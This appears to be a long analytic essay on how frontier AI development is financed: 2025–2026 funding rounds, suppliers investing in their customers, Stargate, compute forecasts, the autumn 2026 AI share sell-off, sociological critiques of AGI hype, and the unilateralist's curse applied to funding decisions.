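OpenAI and Anthropic have had to ask outside investors for money. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion in investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. Amazon would pay $15 billion at first and the other $35 billion only if OpenAI met certain conditions. The round had grown to $122 billion by March, according to youraireference.pages.dev (2026), an AI news site.

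The table lists the main funding rounds of 2025 and 2026. The figures for Anthropic come mostly from SmartAsset, a financial information company. The figures for SpaceX's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, come from *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Main backers | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2025 | Up to $40 billion | SoftBank and others | $300 billion |
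| Anthropic, Series F | September 2025 | $13 billion | ICONIQ, an investment firm, and others | $183 billion |
| xAI | January 2026 | $20 billion | Nvidia, Fidelity, Gulf state funds and others | Not announced |
| Anthropic, Series G | February 2026 | $30 billion | GIC, a Singaporean state fund, and Coatue; also Microsoft and Nvidia | $380 billion |
| OpenAI | February–March 2026 | $122 billion | Amazon $50 billion, Nvidia $30 billion, SoftBank $30 billion | $852 billion |
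| Anthropic, Series H | May 2026 | $65 billion | Cloud companies $15 billion, of which Amazon $5 billion; others | $965 billion |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI), IPO | 2026 | $75 billion | Stock-market investors | $1.77 trillion |
| Anthropic, IPO | November 2026 | $81 billion | Stock-market investors | About $1.5 trillion |
| Anthropic, private sale alongside the IPO | November 2026 | $26 billion | Google $10 billion, Nvidia $10 billion, five other suppliers $6 billion | About $1.5 trillion |

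After Anthropic's IPO, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google held 13.4%, both in non-voting shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, calculates that the two had paid about $51 billion for stakes worth about $308 billion at the offering price. Amazon also holds convertible notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them into shares.

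The Gulf states back several competing AI companies at once. MGX, an investment company founded by Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and Qatar's state fund has invested in xAI and Anthropic. They rarely disclose the amounts, so outsiders can't tell what share of the total funding they supply.

One way to measure funding concentration is to take the private rounds that OpenAI and Anthropic raised in 2026 and ask how much came from the three largest named backers. The rounds add up to $217 billion. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised $110 billion to OpenAI, and Amazon put another $5 billion into Anthropic's Series H, so their share is

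(110 + 5) / (122 + 30 + 65) = 115/217 ≈ 53%.

The three companies' true share may be a little higher, because Nvidia also put an undisclosed amount into Series G. If Amazon never pays its conditional $35 billion, their share falls to 44%. The two IPOs have spread the funding across many more people. Adding them and Anthropic's private sale raises the total to about $399 billion and lowers the three companies' share to 31%, although some of SpaceX's $75 billion will go to rockets.

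The calculation omits the largest sums, because Google and Meta fund their own models from company budgets instead of funding rounds. Counting this spending would make the funding look more concentrated. The calculation also leaves out debt, customers' payments and the Chinese laboratories, and it treats each backer as a single source, although SoftBank, for example, borrows much of what it invests.

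### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Many of the backers in the table also sell to the laboratories they fund. AMD, a chip designer, agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy up to two gigawatts of AMD's chips, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia together promised Anthropic up to $15 billion, and Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

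Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends it all on the chip maker's products. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chip maker has in effect paid $3 billion for $10 billion worth of shares. Suppose also that the shares will be worth $100 billion if the laboratory succeeds and nothing if it fails. An ordinary investor must think success at least 10% likely to expect to break even. The chip maker needs only 3%, so it can invest with much less confidence in success than other investors need.

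This discount disappears when chips are scarce. If another customer would have paid $10 billion in cash for the same chips, the chip maker has given up that sale, and its threshold goes back to 10%. Nvidia has sold nearly everything it could make in recent years, so its investments probably cost it more than they appear to.

Critics worry that such deals make demand for AI look stronger than it is, because part of a supplier's sales comes from its own money. How serious this is depends on the laboratory. Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its IPO and still held $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so most of its investors' money had not yet gone back to suppliers. The worry seems justified for OpenAI. Leaked accounts summarized in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* put its 2025 revenue at $13 billion and its costs at $34 billion, with close to half of those costs paid to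 Microsoft, one of its main shareholders.

Google and Amazon are due to sell far more to Anthropic than they have invested in it. Anthropic must spend at least $121 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computers. Google has invested about $33 billion in Anthropic and Amazon about $18 billion. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can also make another $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. If demand for Claude fell sharply, both suppliers would lose sales at the same time as their shares in Anthropic lost value.

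Suppliers can also help without putting up cash. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic obtained more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. Apollo, an investment firm, led a group of lenders that promised $34.5 billion to a company set up for the deal, which buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps make the chips, will cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt.

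Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest portion guaranteed by Broadcom, $24 billion, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. At the higher rate, the $24 billion would cost $660 million more a year in interest. That figure overstates the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first.

Google gave a similar guarantee to the people who lent $15.2 billion for the buildings. Most of these lenders needed to believe that Broadcom and Google could pay, but did not need to believe in Anthropic, let alone AGI. The exception is the lenders of the unguaranteed $4.5 billion, who bet on Anthropic directly. The executives who gave the guarantees did need a conviction about AI, so borrowing can bring in a lot of outside money and still leave the funding decision with a few companies.

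### Stargate and the meaning of a commitment

On January 21, 2025, President Donald Trump announced at the White House that a new company, Stargate, would invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years, including $100 billion immediately. Its first funders were OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle (a software and cloud company) and MGX. Musk wrote that the funders didn't have the money, and Altman replied that Musk was wrong.

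Days later, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI and SoftBank would each put in $19 billion, and Oracle and MGX $7 billion between them. That makes $45 billion, or 9% of the $500 billion Trump announced. The partners expected to borrow most of the rest or raise it from other investors. Musk, a competitor with reason to embarrass them, was right that they did not have the full amount.

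Stargate still grew, and by September 2025 the partners had chosen sites for nearly seven gigawatts of capacity and planned to invest more than $400 billion over three years. Developers borrow to put up the buildings, Oracle buys the chips, and OpenAI pays Oracle to use them, rather than the partners filling a central fund with cash. OpenAI's contract with Oracle was reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years, or about $60 billion a year, which is more than four times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Stargate's funding therefore depends largely on what OpenAI's future customers and investors will pay.

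Anthropic has signed contracts for more than Stargate's announced total, though it never announced a project on that scale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives a total of $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, half of it due by the end of 2030. That half averages a little over $100 billion a year, while Anthropic's October revenue, multiplied by twelve, was $81 billion. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in likely compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Contracts are more binding than a White House announcement, but suppliers can collect only if Anthropic has the money.

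### What forecasters expected

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, that estimated when AI might transform the economy. She assumed that someone would pay $1 billion for a single training run in 2025, and that this amount would double every two years until it reached 1% of American GDP, or roughly $300 billion today. Spending would reach that level in the early 2040s. She also assumed that a dollar would buy twice as much compute every two and a half years.

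Cotra's $1 billion figure looked bold in 2020, when GPT-3 had cost about $5 million, and it turned out to be about twice the estimated cost of Grok 4. At GPT-3's price, adjusted for Cotra's rate of improvement, $1 billion would have bought about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025. Grok-3 used more than that, 4.6 × 10²⁶, in February 2025 and cost far less.

Cotra may have been too cautious about future spending. If the cost of a run rose 3.5 times a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach her ceiling in about 2030, more than ten years earlier than she forecast. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2026 was already more than 2% of American GDP, but this doesn't exceed her ceiling, because the money buys equipment that will last for years and do thousands of different jobs.

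Training compute can't grow fivefold a year forever if the total computing power of AI chips sold grows only 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates. If a training run used 10% of the world's supply, its successor three years later would need 80%. Laboratories can take a larger share for a while, but eventually chip production has to grow faster or training compute has to grow more slowly.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker modeled how slower growth in compute would affect AI ability. They measure ability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks an AI system can complete. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute and on better algorithms, and researchers need compute for experiments to find those algorithms. Slower compute growth therefore slows the horizon's growth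 both directly and by slowing algorithmic progress. They derive that the horizon's exponential growth rate is proportional to that of compute.

If that is right, the time *t* needed for compute to grow by a factor *F* at a rate of *g* times a year also tells us how long a given gain in ability takes:

*t* = ln *F* / ln *g*.

A gain that comes with a 100-fold increase takes 2.9 years if growth is fivefold a year and 5 years if it is 2.5-fold. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections at the time and found that AI able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than the recent trend implied.

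Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes that AI will not speed up the search for better algorithms enough to make up for scarce compute. This assumption has become harder to defend. Rijo quotes Anthropic's warning to investors in November 2026 that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. If AI does speed up the search for better algorithms, a shortage of money could cause a much shorter delay than the model predicts, though experiments would still need chips.

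### Reaching the frontier and following it

Z.ai spent $312 million in the first half of 2025, a rate that would put its spending for the year at about a fifteenth of Anthropic's. It releases its models with open weights, so anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks. Despite Z.ai's much smaller budget, the model performed at a level that the best closed models had reached only six or seven months earlier.

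Besides skipping most of the leaders' failed experiments, followers can save money through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Chip performance per dollar has also improved by 49% a year since 2023. If better methods also cut the compute required by a factor of three each year, close to Epoch AI's past estimates for language models, a model that cost $500 million to train would cost about $110 million a year later and $25 million the year after that. DeepSeek came close to the frontier in 2024 with funding from a hedge fund.

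Despite its high cost, capable AI soon spreads beyond a few giant companies. Those companies still decide when a new level of ability first appears, because somebody has to pay full price before anyone can follow. Distillation, for example, copies the answers of an existing model, so someone must build that model first. If the leaders stopped spending, the followers would catch up within months and then have to pay the same costs to go further.

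A six-month lead may still matter a great deal, because it is long enough to sign up most of the big customers and perhaps to use the leading model to help build the next one. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Followers can copy much of what the leading models can do without getting much of the revenue, which makes it hard for them to fund a lead of their own.

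### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

On October 30, 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 stock index lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon had reported their results that week, and investors were alarmed by how much cash the spending was using up. A poor forecast from the chip maker Intel added to the losses.

A bigger fall came on November 5, when the S&P 500 lost 4.4% and the Nasdaq entered a correction, meaning a drop of at least 10% from its peak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Two days earlier, Americans had voted in midterm elections and backed limits on data centers. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes investors who feared that the building boom would end early. They seem to have worried more about whether companies could keep building than about whether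 AI worked.

After the October fall, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon each signaled that they would keep spending on data centers and chips, according to Kitson (2026), in *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*. *'Magnificent 7' earnings rush reveals AI spending surge* reports that in the spring these three companies and Meta planned to spend up to about $725 billion in 2026. By the end of October, the planned total was about $740 billion. Amazon and Alphabet had raised their figures, in Amazon's case because memory chips had become more expensive. Microsoft's figure had fallen from $190 billion to about $170 billion, though the two numbers may not cover the same twelve months.

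Financing held up too, at least for the most sought-after company. On November 17, twelve days after the worst of the fall, Anthropic was offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). It eventually sold 980 million at $83, raising about a third more than 825 million shares would have raised at the middle of that range.

Anthropic's suppliers bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price, nearly a quarter of all the money raised. Because they had their own reasons for wanting the sale to succeed, their purchases are weaker evidence of confidence than ordinary investors' purchases. The companies had also set their 2026 budgets before the November fall. Their next results, due in late January and early February, will be the first good evidence of whether the fall changed anyone's plans for 2027.

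## Does belief in AGI make itself true?

People who expect AGI have made some of their own predictions come true by building data centers, hiring researchers and bidding up the value of AI companies. But belief and money cannot make a false technical claim true. AI companies have delivered some of the abilities they promised but not others, so the record fits neither their predictions nor the view that AGI is all hype.

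### How a promise pays for itself

A self-fulfilling expectation is a prediction that helps make itself true by attracting money, staff and political support. Suppose a project has a 30% chance of working if backers fund it and no chance if they don't. Backers who believe the 30% figure fund the project, and their estimate is accurate. If they think it is hopeless, they refuse, nobody builds it, and they seem to have been right too. The overhang before GPT-3, which Gwern blamed on a lack of conviction, was partly an example of this pessimism. If the design could never work, the chance is zero even with funding, so optimistic backers waste their money.

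Sociologists have studied how promises affect technology since at least the early 1990s. The Dutch researcher Harro van Lente followed a project at the chemical company AKZO, where expectations shaped what the researchers worked on and protected the project. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argues that promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when nobody has shown that it is useful but investment has to continue. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown, van Lente et al., 2006) argues that promises change the present by attracting investment, talent and legitimacy.

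OpenAI's history shows how promises about a technology usually attract money, create obligations and draw in rivals. In 2015 its founders promised to work toward human-level AI for everyone's benefit, which brought in donations and researchers. People who accept money then owe their backers a result. OpenAI wrote AGI into its charter in 2018 and took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 to pursue it. Rivals join in because they fear being left behind, as Google did when it declared an internal "code red" after ChatGPT's success.

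Finally, people treat all this activity as evidence that the promise was sound. By the third quarter of 2024, half of American venture capital was going to AI, up from 15% in 2017. An investor who knew nothing about neural networks could reasonably wonder whether other investors had good evidence for the promise.

Other investors' decisions to fund AGI are stronger evidence that it is feasible if they decided independently than if they copied each other. Suppose ten investors each find evidence that is 1.5 times as likely to appear if AGI is feasible as if it is not. If each acted on their own evidence, an eleventh investor who sees all ten invest should multiply the odds that AGI is feasible by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If nine of them copied the first, the eleventh should multiply the odds by only 1.5. An investor who sees only that all ten invested can't tell which of these happened.

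The Expectations Network, a research group founded in 2002, observes that early hype often far exceeds the results, and these sociologists don't claim that promises usually come true.

At OpenAI, Sutskever, who built the systems, was far more confident in such promises than the executives at Microsoft. AI fits badly with the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's well-known finding, from a study of missile guidance, that people who build a technology are often less sure of it than managers and users one step away, who don't see its problems up close.

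### From a small group's vision to a national one

A sociotechnical imaginary is a widely shared vision of a desirable future that institutions support and leaders act out in public. In *Containing the Atom*, Jasanoff and Kim (2009) compared how the United States and South Korea imagined nuclear power. The American government presented itself as a responsible regulator that would contain a dangerous technology. South Korea's government saw nuclear power as "atoms for development", a way to build up the nation. The two countries later responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

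A vanguard vision is a view of the future that a small group holds and wants everyone else to adopt. The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner developed the idea by studying synthetic biology, where a few engineers promoted a future in which people would design organisms from standard parts, much as they design circuits.

AGI was a vanguard vision in 2010, when DeepMind's founders looked for money at a conference on superintelligence. By January 2025, when the American president announced Stargate at the White House, it had gained the support of at least one very powerful institution. The public is less convinced, judging by the limits on data centers that American voters backed in November 2026.

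### Two studies of what AI leaders say

Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes a more durable kind, "deep hype", built on promises that civilization will be transformed at some indefinite date. Hardly anyone can check such promises now.

The study identifies nine kinds of uncertainty in blog posts, interviews, manifestos and company documents by prominent people in AI. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and what it is worth. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that promoters answer each uncertainty with a story that keeps investors interested. AGI can seem close enough to justify immediate investment but too distant for anyone to have to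 deliver it.

This is a plausible description of some speeches, but it is hard to test. Belsunces Gonçalves gives no rule for choosing the statements and used ChatGPT to help find some of the material, so readers can't tell how typical the statements are. Hopeful and fearful statements both count as deep hype, as do early and late dates for AGI, so it is hard to think of anything an AI executive could say that would count against the theory. Some predictions are also more precise than the theory suggests. In 2011, for example, Shane Legg said there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, a specific date that is no longer distant.

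Belsunces Gonçalves credits the term AGI to a 2007 book co-edited by Ben Goertzel, a critic of centralized government, and treats Goertzel's politics as part of what AGI stands for. But Gubrud had used the term ten years earlier in writing about international security, which weakens an important part of the study's historical account.

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, studied much less material but explained the choice. It consists of two essays from autumn 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, about 1,000 words long, and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten times longer. Both men were writing for the general public. Barkett read the essays closely side by side and found four persuasive moves in both:

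- **They reject the role of prophet and then prophesy.** Amodei criticizes AI leaders who talk like a "prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts that AI could double the human lifespan.
- **They make AGI sound like the next stage of history.** Altman reduces years of expensive bets on competing methods to "deep learning worked".
- **They admit risks without changing the forecast.** Altman concedes that the story won't be entirely positive, but immediately says that the benefits are too great to pass up.
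- **They make their companies seem necessary.** The future they describe depends on frontier laboratories, but neither essay discusses revenue, investors or competitors.

Barkett concludes that the companies' position pushes their leaders to write this way, since competitors would normally want to sound different. A simpler explanation for at least some of the similarity is that Amodei worked at OpenAI until the end of 2020, so he and Altman had years to absorb the same ideas from the same colleagues. Barkett accepts that imitation and market pressure may explain part of it, and has no comparable company for contrast.

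Amodei's caveats also limit his forecast more than Barkett acknowledges. Amodei lists five things that could slow AI down, including the speed of experiments in the physical world. He then predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, although he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in that time.

Neither study shows that the leaders' words led anyone to invest. Barkett says that this kind of close reading can't show whether readers were persuaded. Belsunces Gonçalves cites the size of OpenAI's funding rounds, but investors could have joined the later rounds because of its sales figures alone.

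### AGI in place of a business model

In spring 2019 an interviewer asked Altman how OpenAI would make money. He said it had never had revenue, had no plans to make any and had no idea how it might one day do so. OpenAI had made its investors a "soft promise" that once it built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to find a way to pay them back. The audience laughed, and Altman said he really believed it.

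In a December 2024 report for the AI Now Institute, the journalist Brian Merchant argues that the promise of AGI took the place of a business model for OpenAI. Years of low interest rates had accustomed investors to companies like Uber, which lost money while promising enormous scale. OpenAI promised so much more that revenue hardly seemed to matter. After ChatGPT appeared, Merchant argues, the same promise helped sell software to managers who hoped to replace staff.

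Merchant also finds that OpenAI tended to mention AGI when it needed money or was in trouble. It published its charter soon after Musk left, and put "beneficial AGI" in the headline when it announced Microsoft's first investment. In May 2024 the actor Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of imitating her voice, and the company responded by announcing a new safety committee and a model on its "path to AGI". Merchant does not count how often OpenAI mentioned AGI at other times, so the pattern is only suggestive.

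In one exception in his timeline, OpenAI and Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership in January 2023 without mentioning AGI. ChatGPT was less than two months old, and OpenAI by then had a popular product to talk about. This fits the idea that AGI was a substitute for a business, but it also suggests that the company needed the substitute less once it had customers.

Part of Merchant's argument is now out of date. He doubted that selling AI to businesses could pay for the boom, and cited an investor's estimate that the industry needed $600 billion in revenue a year. OpenAI was then making $3.4 billion a year. By October 2026, Anthropic alone had annualized revenue of $81 billion, or 13.5% of the $600 billion. The estimate would be higher today, because the industry's spending has grown enormously since 2024.

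The AI Now Institute makes a different criticism, that the promise of AGI can excuse almost any harm. Its example is Eric Schmidt, who dismissed concerns about AI's effect on the climate because he doubted that people could cooperate well enough to stop climate change without AI. In the funding condition, such a promise makes *V* so large that even a tiny *p* justifies another data center.

Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that when a contract makes money depend on whether AGI exists, as OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft does, the companies may benefit from postponing the announcement or keeping the definition vague.

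In *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao compares OpenAI to a colonial empire. She argues that it takes other people's resources (the work of writers and artists), relies on badly paid labor (including contractors in Kenya who had to read disturbing text) and claims a civilizing mission (AGI for all humanity). She also argues that OpenAI's leaders chose scaling over less expensive kinds of research, and that competition then made scaling look like the only option.

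Hao interviewed many current and former OpenAI employees, so her account is a better guide to what people there believed than a study of public essays. She describes staff who treated AGI more as a faith than a sales pitch. If she is right, many of the people making the promise believed it, and cynical marketing is not the whole explanation. The comparison with empire is less useful for understanding investors, since Microsoft's internal emails were mostly about cloud revenue and competitors rather than a civilizing mission.

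### The TESCREAL thesis

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the search for AGI comes from seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Some followers hope to improve on the human body, some expect superintelligence to transform the world, and some give great weight to people who may live in the distant future. Gebru and Torres trace these ideas to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that this shared outlook explains why rich people fund AGI instead of systems with a defined purpose, which engineers can test properly.

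The early history of the laboratories supports part of this thesis. DeepMind's founders met Thiel through people who expected a technological singularity, and Bankman-Fried was a prominent effective altruist.

But the label covers people who want opposite things. Eliezer Yudkowsky has called for a complete shutdown of advanced AI development, while Goertzel opposes regulating AGI, as Belsunces Gonçalves reports. A theory that groups them together can't predict whether a member will fund a laboratory or try to close it. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh objected in 2023 that Torres's earlier writing on TESCREAL treated rival schools of thought as a conspiracy.

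Grouping movements together also doesn't do much to explain why someone made a particular investment. To know that, we need a record of the backer's reasons, preferably from before the payment. Open Philanthropy's explanation of its 2017 grant to OpenAI is a rare example. It shows the concern with transformative AI that the thesis predicts, but the grant's stated aim was to reduce the danger, not to create a new kind of human. Microsoft was worried about Google, and Khosla says he was worried about China. The thesis therefore helps explain some of the first several hundred million dollars, but not most of the hundreds of billions that followed.

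In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) also complains that AI companies are deploying extremely dangerous technologies without people's consent. This could be true whatever the backers' philosophy. The AI Now Institute, by contrast, holds that warnings of catastrophe make flawed systems look all-powerful, so critics of the AGI companies evidently disagree about how powerful the technology is.

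### Which promises came true?

The critics also made claims we can check. In 2025 the AI Now Institute wrote that tests like FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, measured only a narrow ability to answer closed-ended questions. It also cited scholars who argue that AI cannot create anything and can only remix what people have already made.

FrontierMath has since become too easy. When its hardest tier came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

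This doesn't fully answer the AI Now Institute's argument, because a company may be able to pay for a high score. Fletcher and Khan cite the researcher François Chollet, who argues that enough data and tuning can improve a system's performance on a known type of task without making it much better at learning new ones.

That objection is much weaker against a second result. The Decoder reported that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nobody knew the answer, so OpenAI could not have trained the model on it, and any definition of remixing that covers this result would also cover a great deal of human mathematics.

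The third result comes from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), in which Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded them by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met the standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

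So AI companies have kept the promise that their systems would discover new knowledge, at least in mathematics. They have not yet built the system that OpenAI's charter describes, which would outperform people at most economically valuable work. One research group's tasks cover only a small sample of the economy, but they are the kind of computer-based work that should suit AI best. The benefits OpenAI described when Microsoft first invested in 2019, including help with climate change, affordable health care and economic freedom for everyone, are further away.

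Belief in AGI helped attract the money for the computers behind all three results, but it did not determine the outcomes. The same companies, with much the same convictions and budgets, built models that could overturn an 80-year-old conjecture but failed to produce work that would satisfy an employer.

### What received less money?

Merchant quotes figures from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, on venture capital for AI. Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, received $1.3 billion in 2022, or 1% of the total, and $17.8 billion in 2023, or 18.2%. These figures imply that investment in all other AI companies fell from around $129 billion to $80 billion, though the $129 billion is very approximate because the 1% is rounded. Venture capital was also shrinking generally, so generative AI did not necessarily take the money from the others.

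Some of those other companies make narrow systems for purposes like manufacturing, and such systems are closer to what Gebru and Torres would prefer. Other approaches to general intelligence may also have suffered. Fletcher and Khan describe researchers, including Chollet, who define intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently. A backer who accepted that definition might spend less on giant training runs and more on systems that learn from very little data. The AI Now Institute worries about science as a whole, because officials who expect AGI to make discoveries may see no reason to keep funding scientists.

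It is hard to know what any of these alternatives would have achieved. A neglected approach may have few results only because nobody funded it, like the project in the earlier example that looked hopeless to its backers. But people whose ideas would never have worked can say the same, so a lack of funding isn't evidence that an approach was promising.

### How to tell expectation from performance

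Expectations and performance have mostly risen together, which makes it hard to know which one investors were paying for. Investment that arrived before any performance would be the clearest evidence that expectations drove it. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, is close to such a case. Investors valued it at $30 billion in March 2025, less than a year after he left OpenAI, although it had no product. But they may have been paying for his record, which includes AlexNet, rather than for a promise of superintelligence.

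The timing of investment can also help show whether expectation or performance drives it. Funding should rise after bold predictions and continue despite broken promises if expectation drives it, but follow better models and revenue if performance does. Microsoft's investments in OpenAI partly fit both patterns. The company invested $1 billion in 2019, before OpenAI had any revenue, but announced $10 billion more only after ChatGPT became a hit.

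In September 2025, investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, about 41 times its revenue for that year. At its IPO in November 2026, the company was worth roughly $1.5 trillion, or about 19 times its annualized October revenue. The two revenue figures are not strictly comparable, but the lower multiple suggests that existing business now justifies more of the price. Investors who pay 19 times revenue still expect a lot of growth, but not necessarily AGI.

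The best evidence would be memos investors wrote before they paid, which can show whether they based the price on forecasts of sales or of AGI. Musk's lawsuit made some of Microsoft's internal discussions public. Little similar material has come out about Amazon, SoftBank, Nvidia or the Gulf funds, which together have promised far more than Microsoft did in 2019.

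## Why can the most optimistic backer decide for everyone?

A project that one backer can fund alone goes ahead as soon as one approves, no matter how many others have refused. With enough possible backers, someone will probably overrate a harmful project and fund it, even if they all mean well and judge carefully. The danger falls sharply when a project costs more than any one backer can pay, because several then have to agree.

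### One approval is enough

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, saying that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use Austin as an example of the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a harmful project to go ahead because any one of several actors can start it and the most optimistic one does.

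The curse resembles a problem in auctions, where the winner has usually made the highest estimate of the item's value and has therefore probably paid too much. Bidders aim to benefit themselves, whereas the actors in Bostrom and colleagues' model all want what is best for everyone and still go wrong.

In the model, *N* actors each want to start a project only if its true value to the world is positive. Nobody knows the true value, so each actor makes an estimate, which equals the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and average zero, so the actors are not biased toward optimism. Let *p* be the chance that one actor wrongly approves a harmful project. (In the funding condition, *p* was the chance that a project succeeds.) One actor refuses with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them refuse with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The project starts in every other case, so the chance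 that it starts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Suppose a project's true value is −1 and backers' errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A backer approves the project only if their error is above 1, so a project with one possible backer would start 15.9% of the time. If any one of five backers could pay for it, the chance would be 1 − 0.84134⁵ = 57.8%. It would be 82.2% with ten possible backers and 96.8% with twenty.

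Adding people makes the average estimate more accurate, but it also pushes the highest estimate further above the truth, and the person with the highest estimate decides whether the project starts. This curse has little effect when a project is obviously terrible. At a true value of −3, at least one of five actors would start it only 0.7% of the time. The effect depends on how large the project's harm is compared with people's errors in judging it. Informed people's expectations for AGI range from the end of most diseases to human extinction, so many of them must be making very large errors.

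### When several backers must agree

In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), the economists Sah and Stiglitz compared the two extreme approval rules for a pair of decision-makers. If either can approve a project, it passes with probability *p*(2 − *p*), which is 29.2% for the harmful project above. If both must approve, the probability is *p*², or 2.5%. Requiring both approvals lets through fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

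Bostrom and colleagues analyzed one case in which a project needs several approvals. They found that a majority vote among five actors does nearly as well as knowing the project's true value. The following table, which is only an illustration, applies their assumptions to every level of agreement among five possible backers. The chance that exactly *j* of the five approve is C(5, *j*)*p*ʲ(1 − *p*)⁵⁻ʲ, where *p* is the chance that any one backer approves and C(5, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* backers from five. For example, exactly one backer approves the harmful project 39.7% of the time, so requiring a second backer cuts the chance that it starts from 57.8% to 18.1%.

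| Backers who must agree | Harmful project starts (true value −1) | Good project starts (true value +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| 2 of 5 | 18.1% | 99.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.3% | 81.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.01% | 42.2% |

Requiring a second backer blocks almost no good projects. Requiring all five to agree is a mistake, because one pessimist can then block a good project, and usually somebody does. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse and compare it to vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. If good and harmful projects are equally common, requiring three of the five to agree gives the best average result.

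High costs can protect the public by forcing backers to find partners. Suppose a harmful project costs $10 billion and five people have $5 billion each. Two of them must agree to fund it, so it starts 18.1% of the time. If each of them doubles their fortune, any one of them can fund it alone, and the chance rises to 57.8%.

But if one person holds all the money, the chance falls to 15.9%, because only one person can make the mistake. The drawback is that the good project starts just 84.1% of the time. Funding concentration thus raises the risk of error by letting a wealthy backer act without a partner, but lowers it by reducing the number of people who can make the mistake.

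Requiring several backers to agree is also a weaker safeguard when founders can keep approaching new ones. If a harmful project needs three backers and founders can approach twenty, it starts 63.6% of the time, more often than when any one of five backers can act alone.

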